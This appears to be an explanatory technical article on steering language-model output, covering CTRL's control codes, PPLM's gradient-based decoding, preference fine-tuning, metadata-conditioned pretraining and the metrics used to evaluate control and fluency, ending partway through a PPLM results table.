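# Control codes, plug-and-play decoding and preference fine-tuning as ways to steer text generation

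## What it means to steer text generation

Controlled text generation means making a language model produce text with a property the user chooses, called an attribute, such as positive sentiment, a given topic or a particular style. A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word given the words so far, and a program can use it to extend any text one word at a time. Without steering, the continuation follows whatever the training data made likely. The goal of steering is to shift the probabilities toward the attribute while keeping the text readable.

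In the last four months of 2019, three research groups proposed ways to steer text generation. In September, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) put the control in the training text by training a model on documents that each began with a control code, a label giving the document's source or kind. The same month, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) put it in the weights, the numbers inside a network that training adjusts, by training an existing model further on a reward learned from people's choices between texts. In December, *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) put it in the activations, the intermediate values a network computes as it runs. Its method, PPLM, leaves the weights alone and nudges the activations at each step using a small attribute model, either a word list or a classifier.

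### Predicting and sampling tokens

Language models work in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The probability of a text x with tokens x₁ to xₙ follows from the chain rule:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ)

Here x<ᵢ stands for all the tokens before xᵢ, and the bar means "given". The probability of "The film was dull" is the probability of "The" as an opening, times that of "film" after "The", times that of "was" after "The film", and so on. Training adjusts the weights to make the texts in a large collection as probable as possible, which means predicting the next token well. Generation uses the same factors in order. A program draws a token, appends it, computes the next distribution and draws again.

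How it draws is a choice. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a raw score sᵢ, and a setting called the temperature, T, governs the step from scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at temperature T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 widens the gap to 88% and 12%, and raising it to 2 narrows it to 62% and 38%. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Dathathri and colleagues used k = 10, and Ziegler and colleagues used T = 0.7 for their style experiments.

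Keskar and colleagues illustrate why the sampling method matters with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model assigns the highest probability to Canberra but some to Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling will sometimes produce the wrong city. Always choosing the most likely token avoids this error but tends to cause repetition in longer passages. Temperature and top-k therefore matter a good deal for quality, but they only control how far sampling strays from the most likely tokens. No setting of either will make a text happier or turn its topic toward science.

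### What a prompt could do in 2019

The obvious way to steer a model is to write a suitable prompt. This gave limited control over GPT-2, the OpenAI model that both Ziegler and colleagues and Dathathri and colleagues built on. Developers trained later chat models to follow written requests, so a prompt can now name the desired attribute outright. GPT-2 had no such training and treated a prompt only as the opening of a text to continue. Someone who wanted a cheerful passage had to write a cheerful opening, and the tone might not last.

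Keskar and colleagues described prompts as only "a rough guide or starting point". When it announced GPT-2, OpenAI reported that getting a good sample took a few tries, and that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data, such as Brexit and Miley Cyrus. For finer control, it suggested training the model further, for instance on Amazon reviews so that a user could choose the star rating of a generated review.

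Dathathri and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 produces a wanted topic or sentiment without steering. When it continued neutral openings such as "The issue focused", human annotators judged 11.1% of the passages to be on the wanted topic. In a separate test with openings such as "The potato", 19.3% of the passages had the wanted sentiment. The openings gave no hint of the wanted topic or sentiment, so a carefully written prompt would presumably have done better.

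What the user wants is a different distribution, p(x|a), the probability of a text given the attribute a:

p(x | a) = ∏ p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ, a)

Dathathri and colleagues describe steering as moving from p(x), the distribution over texts that a model learns in training, to p(x|a), the distribution over texts given a desired attribute a. This is difficult because the attribute belongs to the whole text, but the model generates one token at a time. "Good" may open a compliment or follow a "not", and its effect on the sentiment also depends on words the model has not yet generated. A steering method therefore has to estimate, at every token, how the choice will affect the attribute in the finished text.

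Before 2019, researchers had tried to steer text generation through both training and decoding. In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) trained a small network on about 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each labelled for style, sentiment and theme, so that the network directly learned p(x|a), the probability of text x given attributes a. Weighted decoding left the trained model unchanged and raised or lowered the scores of particular words during generation.

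### Sentiment, topic and style

*Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, classifies control over sentiment, topic and style as attribute control, or "soft" control. It distinguishes this from content control, such as requiring a keyword or setting a maximum length, where a simple rule can check whether the text complies.

Sentiment is the emotional tone of a text, usually positive or negative. After the opening "The potato", a PPLM sample steered toward negative sentiment continued "is a pretty bad idea". Topic is what the text is about. Steering toward space turned the opening "The issue focused" into a passage that mentions Russian and American space companies. Style is the manner of writing. Ficler and Goldberg illustrate it with two similarly admiring remarks on films, of which only the first could pass for a professional critic's: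 one begins "A genuinely unique, full-on sensory experience", and the other "OMG... This movie actually made me cry a little bit".

Style is the loosest of these targets. Studies define it differently, so a claim that a system controls style can mean any of several things. Ficler and Goldberg counted a sentence as descriptive if at least 35% of its part-of-speech tags were adjectives, and as personal if it contained "I" or "my". Ziegler and colleagues also wanted descriptive text, but they defined it by asking people to pick the most "vividly descriptive" of four continuations. In CTRL, style mostly means the source of the text. The opening "A knife" becomes a product review under the code Reviews and a scene of terror under Horror, so the subject changes along with the manner.

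### Control at the expense of fluency

Liang and colleagues give a short example of failed steering. A user asks for advice on growing tomatoes and gets the reply "Tomatoes need sun water good grow," which is on topic but hardly English.

Weighted decoding shows how a real system gets there. See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, used it to control the replies of a chat system. With a single feature, each candidate word w gets the score

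log p(w | x<ᵢ) + λ · f(w)

where f(w) measures how far the word has the wanted feature and λ sets the strength. In one test f(w) was the rarity of the word, because the system's replies were dull. The partner in the conversation says that they are studying law. With λ = 0 the reply was "That sounds like a lot of fun!", with an average rarity of 17.1%. At λ = 3 the system added a sensible question about how long the partner had been studying. At λ = 7 it produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at λ = 10 a string of names and foreign syllables with a rarity of 71.9%.

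That last reply is the best of the set if we measure only the attribute. Measuring only fluency would be just as misleading, because a method can preserve fluency perfectly by doing nothing. Dathathri and colleagues note that PPLM at strength zero is the original model. Most steering methods have a similar adjustable strength, and each setting gives one value for control and one for fluency. A comparison that leaves out either value may show only that one team used a stronger setting.

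The same study shows why scoring words one by one approximates p(x|a) poorly. See and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "how" and "what" to make the system ask fewer questions, but this also discouraged statements like "I'm learning how to knit".

### Measuring control

Control effectiveness is the share of generated texts that have the requested attribute, as judged by a person or a classifier. The choice of judge can change the result considerably. For unsteered GPT-2, Dathathri and colleagues' annotators found the wanted sentiment in 19.3% of passages, while a classifier trained on film reviews assigned it to 52.2%. Neutral passages probably explain part of the gap. The annotators could answer "neither", but a classifier with two labels must choose one for every passage, so it will give a neutral passage the wanted label about half the time by chance.

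Classifiers also disagree with each other. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) ran three sentiment classifiers over the same outputs. One system scored 97.6% with one classifier and 81% with another. They report the average of the three classifiers' scores.

Human judges often make A/B comparisons, in which they see two texts from different methods, in random order and without knowing the source of either, and choose the one with more of the attribute. In Dathathri and colleagues' study, three people judged each pair and the majority decided. Ziegler and colleagues likewise report how often a majority of three labelers preferred one model's continuations to another's. These preference rates are relative. If people prefer a model's text 80% of the time, the attribute is not necessarily present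 in 80% of its texts, because the other model's texts may have been worse.

These judgments are noisy too. When Ziegler and his co-authors each picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labelers they had hired 38% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement.

### Measuring fluency and variety

Dathathri and colleagues measured fluency directly by asking three annotators to rate each passage from 1 ("not fluent at all") to 5 ("very fluent") and averaging the ratings.

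Perplexity is the usual automatic substitute. A separate language model M computes the probability of a text S, and the perplexity is

PPL(S) = exp( −(1/|S|) · ln p_M(S) )

where |S| is the length in tokens. If M gave every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, so one can read the number as the count of equally likely options that M faced at each step. Lower is better, with reservations. Perplexity records what M finds probable, and good but unusual prose can score badly. In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test the outputs of Falcon 40B Instruct, a general-purpose model that they steered by prompt, averaged a perplexity above 3,000, while every system built on GPT-2 stayed below 130.

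Lorandi and Belz therefore prefer the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. It takes the log-probability of a sentence, subtracts the log-probability its words would have based on their individual frequencies alone, and divides by length, so that rare words lower the score less. Falcon ranked in the middle on SLOR. Perplexity and SLOR ranked the systems very differently when prompted models were included, and almost identically when they were not. It would take human ratings to establish that SLOR's ranking is better, but perplexity is clearly risky for comparing systems of different kinds.

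Neither number shows whether a system keeps producing the same safe sentence. To measure this repetition, researchers count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Distinct-1 is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the cat sat on the mat" scores 5/6. Distinct-2 and Distinct-3 do the same for pairs and triples. Because words recur, the scores fall as the pool of text grows, so they are comparable only between pools of similar size. Dathathri and colleagues warn that CTRL's scores in their own tests were higher because they had fewer samples from it.

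### KL divergence

The measures so far apply to finished texts. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions, and in this field it shows how far steering has moved a model from where it started. With ρ for the base model and π for the steered one,

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible output y. The unit is the nat, after the natural logarithm.

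Suppose only "good" or "dull" can follow "The film was", and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. Steering toward positive sentiment raises "good" to 0.9 and lowers "dull" to 0.1. The KL divergence of the steered distribution from the base one is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if steering changed nothing, and ln 2, about 0.69 nats, if steering made "good" certain.

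KL divergence is much larger when steering favors a word that was unlikely under the base model. Raising a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 produces a divergence of about 2.8 nats. A penalty on KL divergence therefore permits shifts among ordinary continuations but discourages bizarre ones, which is why both PPLM and preference fine-tuning include one.

The divergences at individual tokens add up over a whole text. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a total of 10 nats in their sentiment task and 6 in their descriptiveness task, over continuations of 24 tokens. That is roughly 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token. For comparison, shifting a two-way choice from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence slightly below the sentiment model's average per token. They also found that allowing more divergence raised the reward but made the text less natural. Divergence doesn't show the direction of the change,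 so a model that had moved just as far toward gloomy text would have the same divergence.

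## Control codes placed before the text in training

Keskar and colleagues used control codes to train CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters (weights), on 140 GB of text. CTRL is a standard transformer with the same general design as GPT-2, so the control comes from the training text alone.

### How the codes enter training

The team began with sources that were already separate: Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news, web pages, translated European Union and United Nations documents, question-and-answer pairs, and posts from 45 subreddits (Reddit's themed forums). They gave each source a code, such as Books for Project Gutenberg, Reviews for Amazon, and Legal for a subreddit where people ask for legal advice. They then cut the text into sequences of 256 tokens for one version of the model and 512 for another, and put the source's code at the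 front of each, so a novel becomes hundreds of sequences that all start with Books.

Training adjusts the weights to minimize

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ, c)

This is the usual next-token loss, with the code c added to the model's input. The model can ignore the code, but doing so raises the loss. Suppose that half the texts beginning "A knife" are reviews and half are horror stories, and that "is" comes next in 60% of the reviews and 10% of the stories. Without codes, the model does best by giving "is" a probability of 35%. When a review continues with "is", the loss on that token is −ln 0.35, or 1.05. With the code, the model can give "is" a probability of 60%, which lowers the loss to 0.51.

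To generate text, the user gives the model a control code, followed by an opening if they want one, and the model continues from there. The code works without an opening because it affects the model's probabilities from the first word on.

### Domain codes, secondary codes and links

Each sequence starts with a domain code, which identifies the source of the text. Secondary codes add detail and appear within the text, often where a new document begins. For example, a review has "Rating:" and a number from 1.0 to 5.0, and a Reddit post has "Title:" or "Text:". A sequence cut from the middle of a long post therefore has a domain code but may lack a secondary code.

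Since secondary codes are part of the text, the model can also generate them. Given the code Reviews and the opening "A knife", CTRL produced one approving sentence, then "Rating: 4.0", then a longer review about cutting meat.

The most flexible codes are web addresses. For pages under the domain code Links, Keskar and colleagues put the page's full address before its text, and CTRL learned how parts of an address relate to what follows, so a user can prompt it with a made-up address. The researchers tried a CNN address ending in "us-president-meets-british-pm" with three different years. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. (The 2007 address was dated September, after Gordon Brown had replaced Blair.) An address ending in "star-spotted" produced an astronomy story when the site was CNN's and a sighting of Winona Ryder when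 it was an entertainment program's.

### The same opening under different codes

To vary the style, Keskar and colleagues kept the opening words the same and changed the domain code. After "Anarchism is", the Wikipedia code produced a definition followed by the history of the term, while the Books code produced a first-person polemic with the short lines of a scanned book. "My neighbor is" led to a complaint about a jerk under the Relationships code and to a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under Legal.

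Rating codes control the sentiment of a review. "Reviews Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, "the best thing on my hair", and "Reviews Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case that was "a complete waste of money". Subreddit codes control the topic. "Running" produced a post by someone aiming to run three miles a day, and "Science" produced a report on bacteria that survive high levels of carbon dioxide.

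Some codes also work in combinations that were absent from the training data. Keskar and colleagues combined Diet, the code for a subreddit on low-carbohydrate eating, with the "English: … German: …" pattern of the translation data. CTRL wrote a series of English-German sentence pairs about losing ten kilograms. The pairs stayed on that subject, whereas those written under the code Translation jumped between subjects. Keskar and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data, where the diet posts ran over many lines and the translations were single lines in shuffled order. In a second example, CTRL was given the code Politics with a French title and wrote a French post about American immigration policy. Two successful examples are too few to establish how often such combinations work.

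### Penalized sampling

Keskar and colleagues wanted the accuracy of always taking the most likely token without the repetition. Their solution, penalized sampling, lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the generated text:

pᵢ = exp( sᵢ / (T · Iᵢ) ) / Σⱼ exp( sⱼ / (T · Iⱼ) )

The only addition to the temperature formula is Iᵢ, which equals θ if token i has already appeared and 1 if it has not. The CTRL paper recommends near-greedy sampling, which almost always takes the most likely token, with θ at about 1.2.

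Suppose a used token has a score of 12 and the best unused one has a score of 9. The penalty divides the used token's score by 1.2, giving 10, so it still ranks first. If its score had been 10, the penalty would have reduced it to 8.3, and the unused token would have ranked first. A word can therefore recur if the model is confident enough, which is why the CTRL paper says that the method needs a model with reliable probabilities. The formula fails for scores below zero, because dividing −2 by 1.2 gives −1.7, which makes the repeated token more likely.

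The penalty increases variety within a text by breaking loops and favoring new words. But greedy sampling removes the randomness across texts, so the same code and opening always give the same continuation. A user who wants ten different five-star reviews has to raise the temperature or vary the opening. Keskar and colleagues judged the balance from samples and did not measure either kind of variety.

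### Source attribution

The codes can also run backwards. Given a text, the user can ask which code makes it most probable, and so which source it most resembles. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

The program computes p(x | c), the probability of the text x under each domain code c, and ranks the results. The term p(c) is the probability of each source before anyone looks at the text. Setting p(c) by the amount of training data favored the large sources too heavily, so Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same value. The ranking then depends only on p(x | c).

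The rankings are often sensible. Project Gutenberg ranks first for the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, and the legal advice subreddit ranks first for a sentence about a landlord suing for unpaid rent, ahead of two subreddits about money. But small changes to a text can reorder the list. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, a subreddit for unpopular opinions ranks first and one for conspiracy theories second. Without the full stop, the top two are a subreddit for simple explanations and one for science.

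The same two sources also rank first for "Global warming is a real phenomenon", again without a full stop. The paper uses such cases to warn that attribution does not show whether a claim is true, since people argue both sides in the same places. The ranking describes correlations in the training data, including cultural associations, and the paper says it should not be used to judge right and wrong. A high rank also does not prove that a source contains the text, because the calculation only compares how well the text fits each source.

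### What else a code brings

A control code covers everything its training texts have in common. CTRL's closest code to positive sentiment is "Reviews Rating: 5.0", which stands for a five-star Amazon review. Text generated with it praises a product and usually mentions how long the writer has owned it. A user who wants a cheerful weather report has no code for cheerfulness separate from product reviews. They could combine the rating with another domain code, but the model saw ratings only in reviews during training.

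Other codes also reproduce incidental features of their training text. Several of the invented CNN addresses led the model to generate "JUST WATCHED" and "MUST WATCH", which are labels from the site's video player. Given the Horror code without an opening, the model wrote a first-person forum post that is mostly about the narrator's divorced parents. The post imitates fairly well how people on that subreddit begin a story, though a user may have wanted something frightening sooner. These side effects occur because the training loss rewards the model for predicting all of the text that follows a code, including video labels as well as tone.

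The set of codes is also fixed before training begins. CTRL has about fifty domain codes, and none of them stands for "polite" or "formal". Web addresses can serve as additional codes, but only for properties that an address can express.

The codes' reliability is harder to judge from the original work. Keskar and colleagues print about two dozen samples but don't report how often a code has its intended effect, so that evidence comes from other teams' tests.

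### Adding codes by fine-tuning

A trained model can learn new codes through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of text. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) fine-tuned CTRL to follow codes for arguments. Each code combines a topic, a stance and an aspect, which is the specific point the argument addresses. For example, "Nuclear energy CON cancer" is the code for an argument against nuclear power that concerns cancer.

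"Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation" uses 1.6 million argumentative sentences on eight topics, with classifiers identifying the stance and aspect of each. It groups sentences with the same topic, stance and aspect into one document and puts a control code giving all three before every sequence of 256 tokens, as in the original training of CTRL. It does this separately for sentences from Reddit and from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

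To test control, they checked whether the requested aspect, or a synonym, appeared in the generated argument. It did in 79% of cases for the Reddit model and 74% for the Common Crawl model, but in only 8% for a comparison model fine-tuned on sentences that were not grouped by aspect. The comparison model received the same codes when generating, so the gap shows that the control comes from the labels in training. A word match is a modest test, however, because an argument can contain "cost" without being about cost.

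The results for stance need more caution. A classifier compared each argument with the stance in its code, giving F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.78 to 0.83, and found no argument in about 15% of the outputs. But Schiller and colleagues had used the same classifier to label the training sentences, so any mistakes it makes consistently would count as successes.

### Tags for preferred text

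A code can also label text as good or bad. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023. They put a "good" or "bad" tag before each segment of text during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They chose the tag using an automatic score for how well the segment matched human preferences. The model still learned from the bad text, but under its own tag, and the user asked for good text when generating. According to Castillo and colleagues, this reduced undesirable output, even in response to prompts meant to provoke it, and preserved performance on other tasks.

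The tag avoids one weakness of source codes, because good and bad segments can come from any source. But it is still a single attribute that the developers must choose before training.

### Web addresses in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea for a different goal, making training more efficient. Metadata is information about a document, such as its address, author or date. For the first 90% of training, the paper's method, MeCo, puts a site name such as en.wikipedia.org before each document and computes the loss only on the document's text. The last 10%, a "cooldown", uses text alone so that the model also works without a site name.

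Models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7 with MeCo and 55.7 with standard training across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so MeCo achieved the same score with a third less data. Each result comes from a single run, but MeCo improved scores at every model size tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters.

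Web addresses could still steer the model after the cooldown. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9 with "www.factmonster.com", a trivia site, before the question, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Suitable invented addresses, such as "factquizmaster.com", also helped, raising MeCo's average across the ten tests by 0.5 points and the standard model's by 0.1. Starting from Wikipedia's address made both models less likely to produce toxic text, especially MeCo.

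An experiment by Gao and colleagues helps to explain the gain in efficiency. When they replaced each site name with a random string, the average stayed at 56.7, so for learning, the label only needs to group documents that belong together. Steering presumably requires meaningful names, because nobody could invent a useful new address from random strings.

### Which labels help

Other teams have found the gain in efficiency less dependable. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with three kinds of label: full web addresses, quality scores, and a topic with a format. Only web addresses sped up learning, and the model trained with them reached the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens. That gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples, with a final score of 47.8 against the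 standard model's 46.7. With no examples, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Their run of MeCo did no better than standard training. They think this may be because they used different data, models and test software.

The follow-up paper *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the other labels had been too coarse. Quality scores rounded to whole numbers, which left three levels, gave no gain, but the same scores to one decimal place worked about as well as web addresses. Open-ended topic descriptions saved 20 billion tokens of training. Giving both an address and a fine quality score brought no lasting extra benefit.

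For steering, the ranking was different. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, the topic and format labels that had not sped up training gave the clearest control. The authors strengthened them with a guidance factor γ:

s = s₀ + γ · (s꜀ − s₀)

The model scores the next token once without the label (s₀) and once with it (s꜀), and γ multiplies the difference. At γ = 0 the label has no effect, γ = 1 is ordinary use of a code, and higher values strengthen its effect further. The model must also learn to predict text without labels, so the label was left empty in 10% of the training text. CTRL was always trained with a code, so it did not learn to do this.

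GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated continuations of 50 health prompts from 1 to 10 for qualities such as correctness and relevance. The average was 8.01 without a label, 8.26 with "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article", and 9.07 with the label and guidance at γ = 1.5. On history prompts, the label alone made no clear difference (5.35 and 5.23), but guidance raised the rating to 7.15. For a model pretrained without labels, the same guidance slightly lowered the health rating and raised the history rating to 6.04. These ratings mix quality with control, and text can follow a label closely while being wrong. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, the model pretrained with labels explained that Julius Caesar died because "he wore too much jewelry", which fits the label but is false.

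### When labels in training do harm

A model that always sees a label during training may learn to rely on it. When Gao and colleagues left out the cooldown and trained only on text with site names, the average score without a site name fell to 50.3, well below that of standard training.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied the cause on artificial languages whose rules they knew. Each string came from a grammar with five levels, and at each level one of two sets of rules applied, which makes 32 possible grammars. The labels named the rules used at none, one, three or all five levels, and half of the training strings had no label. In the test, the model had to complete a string grammatically from its beginning, without labels. The table gives the share of correct completions.

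| Levels labelled in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 |

With five tokens to go on, the models that had seen detailed labels failed almost completely. By 25 tokens, all of the models with labels did slightly better than the one without. The reason becomes clear if we write out what any model must do when it has no label:

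p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ) = Σ꜀ p(xᵢ | x<ᵢ, c) · p(c | x<ᵢ)

The model has to judge from the text so far which kind of text it is, the term p(c | x<ᵢ), so source attribution is a hidden step in every prediction. Higuchi and colleagues looked for that judgment in the models' activations and found that after short prompts the models with detailed labels were close to guessing. This fits the result for web addresses, which helped only when the prompt included five worked examples. The source of real text is easier to identify than the source of these strings, so a collapse to zero is unlikely in practice.

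### Later designs

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) used location labels to help models choose between facts that vary by place, such as when the school year starts in the United States and Australia. They pretrained models on news with the address, country and continent before each article, then asked each question for two places. Both these models and the comparison models received the place in the prompt. With the labels in training, the model's preferred answer changed correctly with the place on 7.78% of question pairs, up from 6.04%, at one billion parameters, and on 24.13%, up from 21.36%, at three billion. Increasing the model size raised this share far more than adding the labels did.

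Some large released models have also trained on labeled text. The report on *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, describes placing a readable line before each training text that gives the text's type, language, subject area and source. The stated purpose is efficient learning, as in MeCo.

Castillo and colleagues argue that anyone who picks a small, fixed set of codes by hand has to restart training when a new need arises. They derived the 844 codes for their model, Mancelle-3B, from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the activations of another language model into thousands of separate features. A program marks which features are present in each short segment of the training text, so the codes can change within a document. The user can ask the model to include a feature or avoid it.

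In CTRL, the code is one token among others, and later text can outweigh it. In Mancelle, a separate network reads the codes and passes the result to the part that generates text, and the text cannot alter the codes. Mancelle's training text also joined segments from different documents, which made the preceding text a poorer guide and the codes more useful.

Mancelle-3B's developers report that, in their own tests, the model can be steered more strongly than comparable open models can with prompts or changes to activations, stays fluent, and resists prompts written to defeat the steering. They call its steering competitive in strength with that of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was trained on over twenty times as much text, and its resistance much higher.

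Even 844 codes do not cover everything a user might want, so an added step translates a one-sentence request into a mixture of codes. For requests that were new to it, the mixtures had a cosine similarity of 0.41 to those fitted from labelled examples, where 1 is a perfect match.

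## Plug-and-play decoding with a classifier's gradients

PPLM steers an already trained model, the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whereas CTRL has to learn its codes in training. A user who wants a different attribute replaces the attribute model and keeps GPT-2. Dathathri and colleagues took the approach, and the name "plug and play", from a 2017 method that steered an image generator with a classifier.

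### How PPLM generates one token

PPLM alters GPT-2's stored record of the text so far. As a transformer processes text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To predict the next token, each layer uses the keys to calculate how much weight each earlier token should get, then combines the values according to those weights. Programs store the keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token. Dathathri and colleagues call this store H_t, where t is the current position.

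The earlier text affects the next prediction only through H_t, so changing H_t changes the continuation without changing the words already written. The PPLM paper calls such changes "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

For each new token, the program goes through six steps:

1. It runs GPT-2 forward to get the probabilities of the next token. This is the forward pass.
2. It uses the attribute model to compute a score, log p(a|x), which is higher the more the text appears to have the attribute a.
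3. It works backward through the same calculation to find the gradient. For every number in H_t, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly. This is the backward pass.
4. It adds a small step in the direction of the gradient to ΔH_t, a running total of changes that starts at zero. It then repeats the first three steps with H_t + ΔH_t, and makes 3 to 10 such updates in all.
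5. It runs GPT-2 forward again with H_t + ΔH_t in place of H_t, which gives new probabilities for the next token.
6. It mixes these with the original probabilities and draws a token.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH_t ← ΔH_t + α · g / ‖g‖^γ,  with g = ∇ log p(a | H_t + ΔH_t)

where g is the gradient and ‖g‖ is its length. The step size α sets how far each update goes, and it serves as the main control over strength. The exponent γ sets how much the length of the gradient matters. At γ = 0 the step is proportional to the gradient, so a steep score causes a large jump. At γ = 1 only the direction of the gradient counts, and every step has length α. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used γ = 1, α = 0.03 and ten updates per token. For topics they used γ = 1.5, α = 0.01 and three updates.

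They made two further changes for topics. The program adjusts the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens, which they found gave more fluent text. It also divides each gradient by the size of the largest gradient so far instead of by its own size, so it takes smaller steps where a topic word is unlikely to fit. The goal was for a topic word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every position.

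### Word lists and small classifiers

The simpler attribute model is a list of words about a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a | x) = log Σᵢ p_{t+1}(wᵢ)

Steering with a list of words needs no training. Dathathri and colleagues copied their word lists from an educational website, and the one for space has only 18 entries, including "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut".

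Updating H_t for a word list also makes related words outside the list more likely. In a passage steered toward science, GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before "laws", the first word from the list. Weighted decoding, which raises the listed words' probabilities directly, does not have this effect. When Dathathri and colleagues tested a version that multiplied those probabilities by 11, annotators judged 35.7% of its passages to be on topic, compared with 47.8% for PPLM.

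No short list of words captures sentiment well, so the team trained a classifier for it. The classifier has a single layer, with about a thousand weights for each label, and its input is the average of GPT-2's final activations over the text. It was trained on sentences from film reviews, but it also worked for openings unrelated to film, such as "The potato" and "The lake".

The classifier scores the text one token ahead. To improve that score, the program must compute how a change in H_t would affect the text after the next token, but it hasn't drawn that token yet. Drawing a token is also a discrete choice, so a gradient cannot pass through it. PPLM instead feeds GPT-2 an average of the candidate tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "dull" has 0.3, the input is 0.7 times the vector for "good" plus 0.3 times the vector for "dull". This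 average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the program can compute a gradient. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate. They also call the approach greedy, because it accounts only for the effect on the next token.

### Two restraints on the updates

Optimizing only for a higher score would soon make the text incoherent, so PPLM uses two restraints to keep its output close to the original GPT-2's.

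One constraint is a penalty on the KL divergence between the new and original next-token probabilities. The program subtracts this divergence, multiplied by λ = 0.01, from the attribute score before computing the gradient.

The other restraint applies after the updates. The program draws the token from a geometric mean of the new probabilities p̃ and the original ones p:

x_{t+1} ~ (1/β) · p̃^m · p^(1−m)

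Here β makes the probabilities sum to 1, and the exponent m is between 0.8 and 0.95. The program would use only the new probabilities at m = 1 and only GPT-2's at m = 0.

Suppose GPT-2 gives the words on the science list a combined probability of 0.02, and the updates raise this to 0.10. If we treat each group of words as a single option and set m = 0.9, the listed words get 0.10^0.9 · 0.02^0.1, or 0.085, and all other words get 0.90^0.9 · 0.98^0.1, or 0.908. Dividing by their sum gives the listed words a probability of about 0.086, so the mixing reverses only a small part of the increase.

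The reduction is much larger when the updates favor a token that GPT-2 had given a very low probability. If they raise the token's probability from one in a million to 0.5, the same calculation reduces it to 0.2.

The KL penalty has little effect in the science example. Raising the topic words' total probability from 0.02 to 0.10 improves the attribute score by 1.6 and produces a divergence of about 0.08 nats. Multiplied by λ, that becomes a penalty of less than 0.001. Such a small penalty would do little to stop PPLM from raising the probability much further, and PPLM does overuse topic words when α is high.

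### Gradients against reranking

An attribute model can also control text without gradients, through reranking. The program generates several passages, scores each one with the attribute model and keeps the best. To separate the effects of reranking and gradient updates, Dathathri and colleagues compared plain GPT-2 with versions that used reranking, gradient updates or both. The versions with reranking also threw out passages with too much repetition.

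The tests covered seven topics, two sentiments and one style, clickbait, for which the team trained another small classifier. The table gives the percentage of passages that human annotators judged to have the attribute, followed by the average fluency rating on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Version | Topic | Sentiment | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1% (3.60) | 19.3% (3.54) | 36.3% (3.46) |
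| Reranking | 15.8% (3.68) | 41.5% (3.65) | 48.9% (3.25) |
| Gradients | 46.9% (3.39) | 39.6% (2.79) | 33.3% (2.85) |
| Both | 51.7% (3.52) | 73.7% (3.29) | 60.7% (2.97) |

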